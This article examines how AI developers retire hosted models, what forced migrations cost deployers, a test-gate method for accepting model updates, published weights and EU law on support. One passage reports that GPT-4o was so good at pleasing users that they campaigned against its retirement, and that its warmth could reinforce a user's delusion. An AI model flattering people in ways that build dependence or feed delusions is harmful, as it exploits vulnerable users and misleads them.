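These periods are short by the standards of long-lived software. Microsoft issued free security updates for Windows 10 for just over ten years, from July 2015 to October 2025. Those updates repaired the copy that customers already had, and that copy still ran after support ended, though with growing security risks. A developer that supports a hosted model may only keep it available, without ever repairing its weights, and when the period ends, customers can no longer use it. Anthropic has a separate category,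 "legacy", for models that still run but no longer receive updates. No model in its current table has that status, and the models it has retired went straight from active to deprecated, meaning that they had a retirement date.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o has gone out of service in stages, because OpenAI offered it in several products:

- In August 2025, OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then restored it for paying users after complaints.
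- On 13 February 2026, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again.
- Four days later, it withdrew chatgpt-4o-latest, the API's name for ChatGPT's version of the model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* dates the notice to 18 November 2025.
- On 3 April, business and education customers lost it in their custom chatbots, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.
- On 14 January 2027, OpenAI will shut down two dated versions in the API.

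After OpenAI first removed GPT-4o, Sam Altman assured users that they would get ample notice of any later removal (Nairametrics, *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13*, 2026). ChatGPT users got 15 days' notice of the second one. OpenAI (2026) justified the decision on the grounds that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) puts this at about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users.

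Many of them objected that GPT-5.2 was not an equivalent replacement. OpenAI had added safeguards to detect possible health problems and to discourage the kind of relationship that some users had formed with GPT-4o. One user wrote that every model can say "I love you" but only GPT-4o "made me feel it". VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that Terre, a critic of GPT-4o, saw the campaign to save it as evidence that it was unsafe, because it was so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement.

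Warmth that a lonely user values can also reinforce another person's delusion, so removing it can fix a problem for one user and make the model worse for another. OpenAI states that it used feedback from GPT-4o's users to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The users who had asked for the changes therefore had to switch to a newer model to get them.

Software companies also disappoint loyal users when they end support for old versions, but the cost of keeping an old AI model available is different. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones. A hosted model needs chips reserved to answer requests, even if few people send any. Storing the weights costs far less. At two bytes per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up about two terabytes, which costs a few hundred dollars a year to store at ordinary cloud prices.

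Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for the long term, and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. It acknowledges that retirement forces users to switch models, takes models away from researchers who want to compare them, and carries risks for safety and possibly for the welfare of the models. Preserving the weights allows a model to be brought back later, but does not help a deployer whose product has stopped working in the meantime.

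### What a forced move costs

OpenAI advises deployers to send typical requests to both the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching. The amount of rewriting a program needs varies. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash requires changing how a program calls outside tools and limits the model's reasoning. A program that writes the opening words of the model's answer has to stop doing so.

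A compatible replacement can also raise costs. Google will send requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December 2026. Existing programs should keep working, and the price per token is the same. But Carbon can use more thinking tokens on complex tasks, which makes answers slower and more expensive. Google therefore tells deployers to check their output limits and how long their programs wait for an answer.

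Deployers who have fine-tuned a model lose that work as well, because OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with the base model. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers will be unable to train new versions there. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o will shut down on 14 January.

Some deployers doubt that a suitable replacement exists. In one thread on OpenAI's forum, a user asks the company to keep GPT-4.1 until there is "a Genuine Behavioral Replacement". In another, a game developer worries that retiring an image model will break a project's visual identity. Others are unsure what is being retired. *Clarification needed* asks whether OpenAI's notice covers only the dated version of GPT-5 mini or the undated name too. OpenAI's list of retirements includes both.

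Moving to new models can be expensive relative to the cost of building a product. In an invented example, a company spends $200,000 building a product and $40,000 on testing and rewriting each time it moves to a new model. If each model lasts 14 months, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, the company has to move four times in five years. The moves cost $160,000, or 44 percent of the total, excluding fees for using the model. If the rest of the product also needs maintenance at the average IBM rate, a fifth of the development cost per year, the moves and other maintenance together make up 64 percent of the total.

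For deployers, most of the cost may therefore fall after release, as it does with software, even though this does not seem to be true for the companies that train the models. The size of that share depends on the cost of moving to a new model, for which there is little public data. A new model may also be better or cheaper, so a deployer might have switched anyway. AI coding agents could make the rewriting cheaper, though the deployer would still have to test the result. OpenAI already offers a tool in Codex that helps with the rewriting.

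### Deciding whether to accept an update

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that deployers treat each change of model like an update to any other software they depend on, because a provider can change a model's weights, safety rules or serving infrastructure without changing its name. Release notes describe general improvements, and a provider cannot know that a particular customer's billing program needs dates in a certain format, so the deployer has to define what counts as a fault.

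Their method has four steps:

1. The deployer writes a "production contract", a set of rules for acceptable behaviour with measurable thresholds.
2. It groups its test prompts by the kind of harm a failure would do, runs each prompt several times, and records the model's name and the time.
3. It scores each group separately and compares the scores with the contract.
4. If any group misses its threshold, a "compatibility gate" blocks the update until someone has reviewed it. The deployer can then rewrite its prompts, change its workflow or switch to a fallback model, and test again.

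The contract for an assistant that writes code for a company's servers might require more than 95 percent of its database code to pass the tests. Every answer in JSON, a strict format that programs use to exchange data, would have to be valid, and no answer could break the security rules.

Scoring the groups separately matters because an update can improve the average and still break things that worked. Researchers call a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. Let *a* be the old accuracy, *b* the new accuracy, *f*⁺ the share of cases that the update fixes and *f*⁻ the share of negative flips. Then

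*b* = *a* + *f*⁺ − *f*⁻.

If accuracy rises from 80 to 85 percent, the share of negative flips (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) could be anywhere from 0 to 15 percent. In the worst case, 150 of a deployer's 1,000 test cases would stop working after the update.

Chishti and colleagues tried the method on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 prompts covering authentication, data validation and structured output such as JSON, and ran each prompt three to five times per model. The database and authentication code remained fairly stable, but the structured output often changed. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in extra data, and two models added explanations to answers that should have contained only code. Such changes could break a program that expects one exact format, even if a human reader would find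 the answers acceptable.

The trial shows that a deployer can carry out the method, but not how often updates break products. Chishti and colleagues do not report failure rates, and some of their comparisons are between a small model and a large one rather than between a model and its update. They also used Claude's website, where they could not hold the exact model version constant. One function passed every test with Sonnet 4 and failed one of them the next day, which they take as a sign of an unannounced change. But they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so chance could explain the failure.

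Better measurements of breakage are scarce, and the best-known one is old. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing dropped from 52 to 10 percent between March and June 2023. Much of the drop occurred because the later version put formatting marks around its code, so the code itself was not necessarily worse.

Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the thresholds is difficult. Suppose a model produces valid JSON 99.9 percent of the time and the contract requires 100 percent. In a test of 500 answers, the chance of no failure is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 percent, so the gate would raise an alarm 39 percent of the time even if nothing had changed. A small test can miss real failures. With 40 answers, roughly the number each group in the trial had per model, a model that fails 5 percent of the time has a 13 percent chance of passing.

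A gate also works only if the deployer can hold back the new version. If a provider announces a new version and keeps the old one running, the deployer can stay with the old one while it tests. If the provider changes the model behind an existing name, users already have the new behaviour by the time a test detects it, and the deployer can only test often and keep a fallback ready. Even after an announced update, the gate can delay the switch only until the old version is retired, which at Anthropic can be 60 days away. Testing is still useful because the deployer learns early which parts of its product it has to rewrite.

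### Published weights

A deployer can avoid forced retirement by running a model whose weights are public. It can keep the same model file and serving software for as long as it has suitable hardware, but it must pay to run the model and either maintain it or find someone who will.

A developer that publishes a model gives up control of it. The developer can withdraw or repair a hosted model because every request passes through its servers, but a published model is a file on other people's machines. The developer can delete the original from its own page, upload a corrected version and ask everyone to switch, but it can't change or delete the copies people have already downloaded.

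Published software has the same limitation, yet security patches for it often spread widely because they protect the people who install them. A patch that stops a model from helping with cyberattacks protects other people, so anyone who wants that help has no reason to install it. They can also remove the filters or train the model to stop refusing. Publishing weights is therefore more serious than publishing most programs, at least for faults that involve misuse.

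This gives developers a reason to deal with such abilities before release. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026 and whose weights it published in November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. That doubled its failure rate, but it still scored far above its predecessor's 33 percent. Much of the remaining skill may come from general programming ability, which Moonshot could hardly remove without making the model less useful.

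### Model life cycles and support in EU law

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, versions built from the same pre-training run share one life cycle, even if they have different names. If OpenAI made GPT-5.1 by training GPT-5 further, the two are legally one model, even though OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 in December 2026 and GPT-5.1 in April 2027. The provider must keep the model's documentation up to date throughout the life cycle, but it does not have to keep any particular version available.

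A deployer that passes the guidelines' threshold, a third of the original model's training computation, has a provider's duties only for its own modification. For training that adjusts all the weights, a common estimate of the computation is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *N* stays the same when a deployer trains an existing model further, so it would need about a third as many tokens as the original training. For a model that learned from 15 trillion tokens, that is 5 trillion. TuringThinker-7B's patch involved six passes over about 269,000 examples. Even at a generous 10,000 tokens per example, this comes to 16 billion tokens, or 0.3 percent of that threshold.

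If a deployer cannot find out or estimate how much computation was used to train the original model, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead. It is a third of 10²³ calculations for most general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those that pose systemic risk. Ordinary fine-tuning will rarely reach either threshold, so most deployers that adapt a model will not take on a provider's duties.

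The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation on the security of digital products, comes closer to a software support period. The text adopted in 2024 requires manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the time they expect people to use the product if that is shorter. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027.

A chatbot app that people install on their phones is a product under the Act. The model on the company's servers is probably part of that product, because the Act includes remote processing that the manufacturer is responsible for and that the product needs in order to work. A model that a company offers only through an API probably falls outside the Act, as does free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Whether the Act covers published weights will depend on their licence and on how the developer makes money from them.

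Where the Act does apply, it concerns security. A model that flatters its users or loses its old personality has no vulnerability in this sense. A manufacturer could also replace the model several times within the five years. It may limit support to the latest version, but only if users of earlier versions can get that version for free and without extra costs to adapt their hardware and software. Deployers who have to rewrite their prompts and code for a new model bear such costs, but the Act probably does not protect them if they buy only API access.
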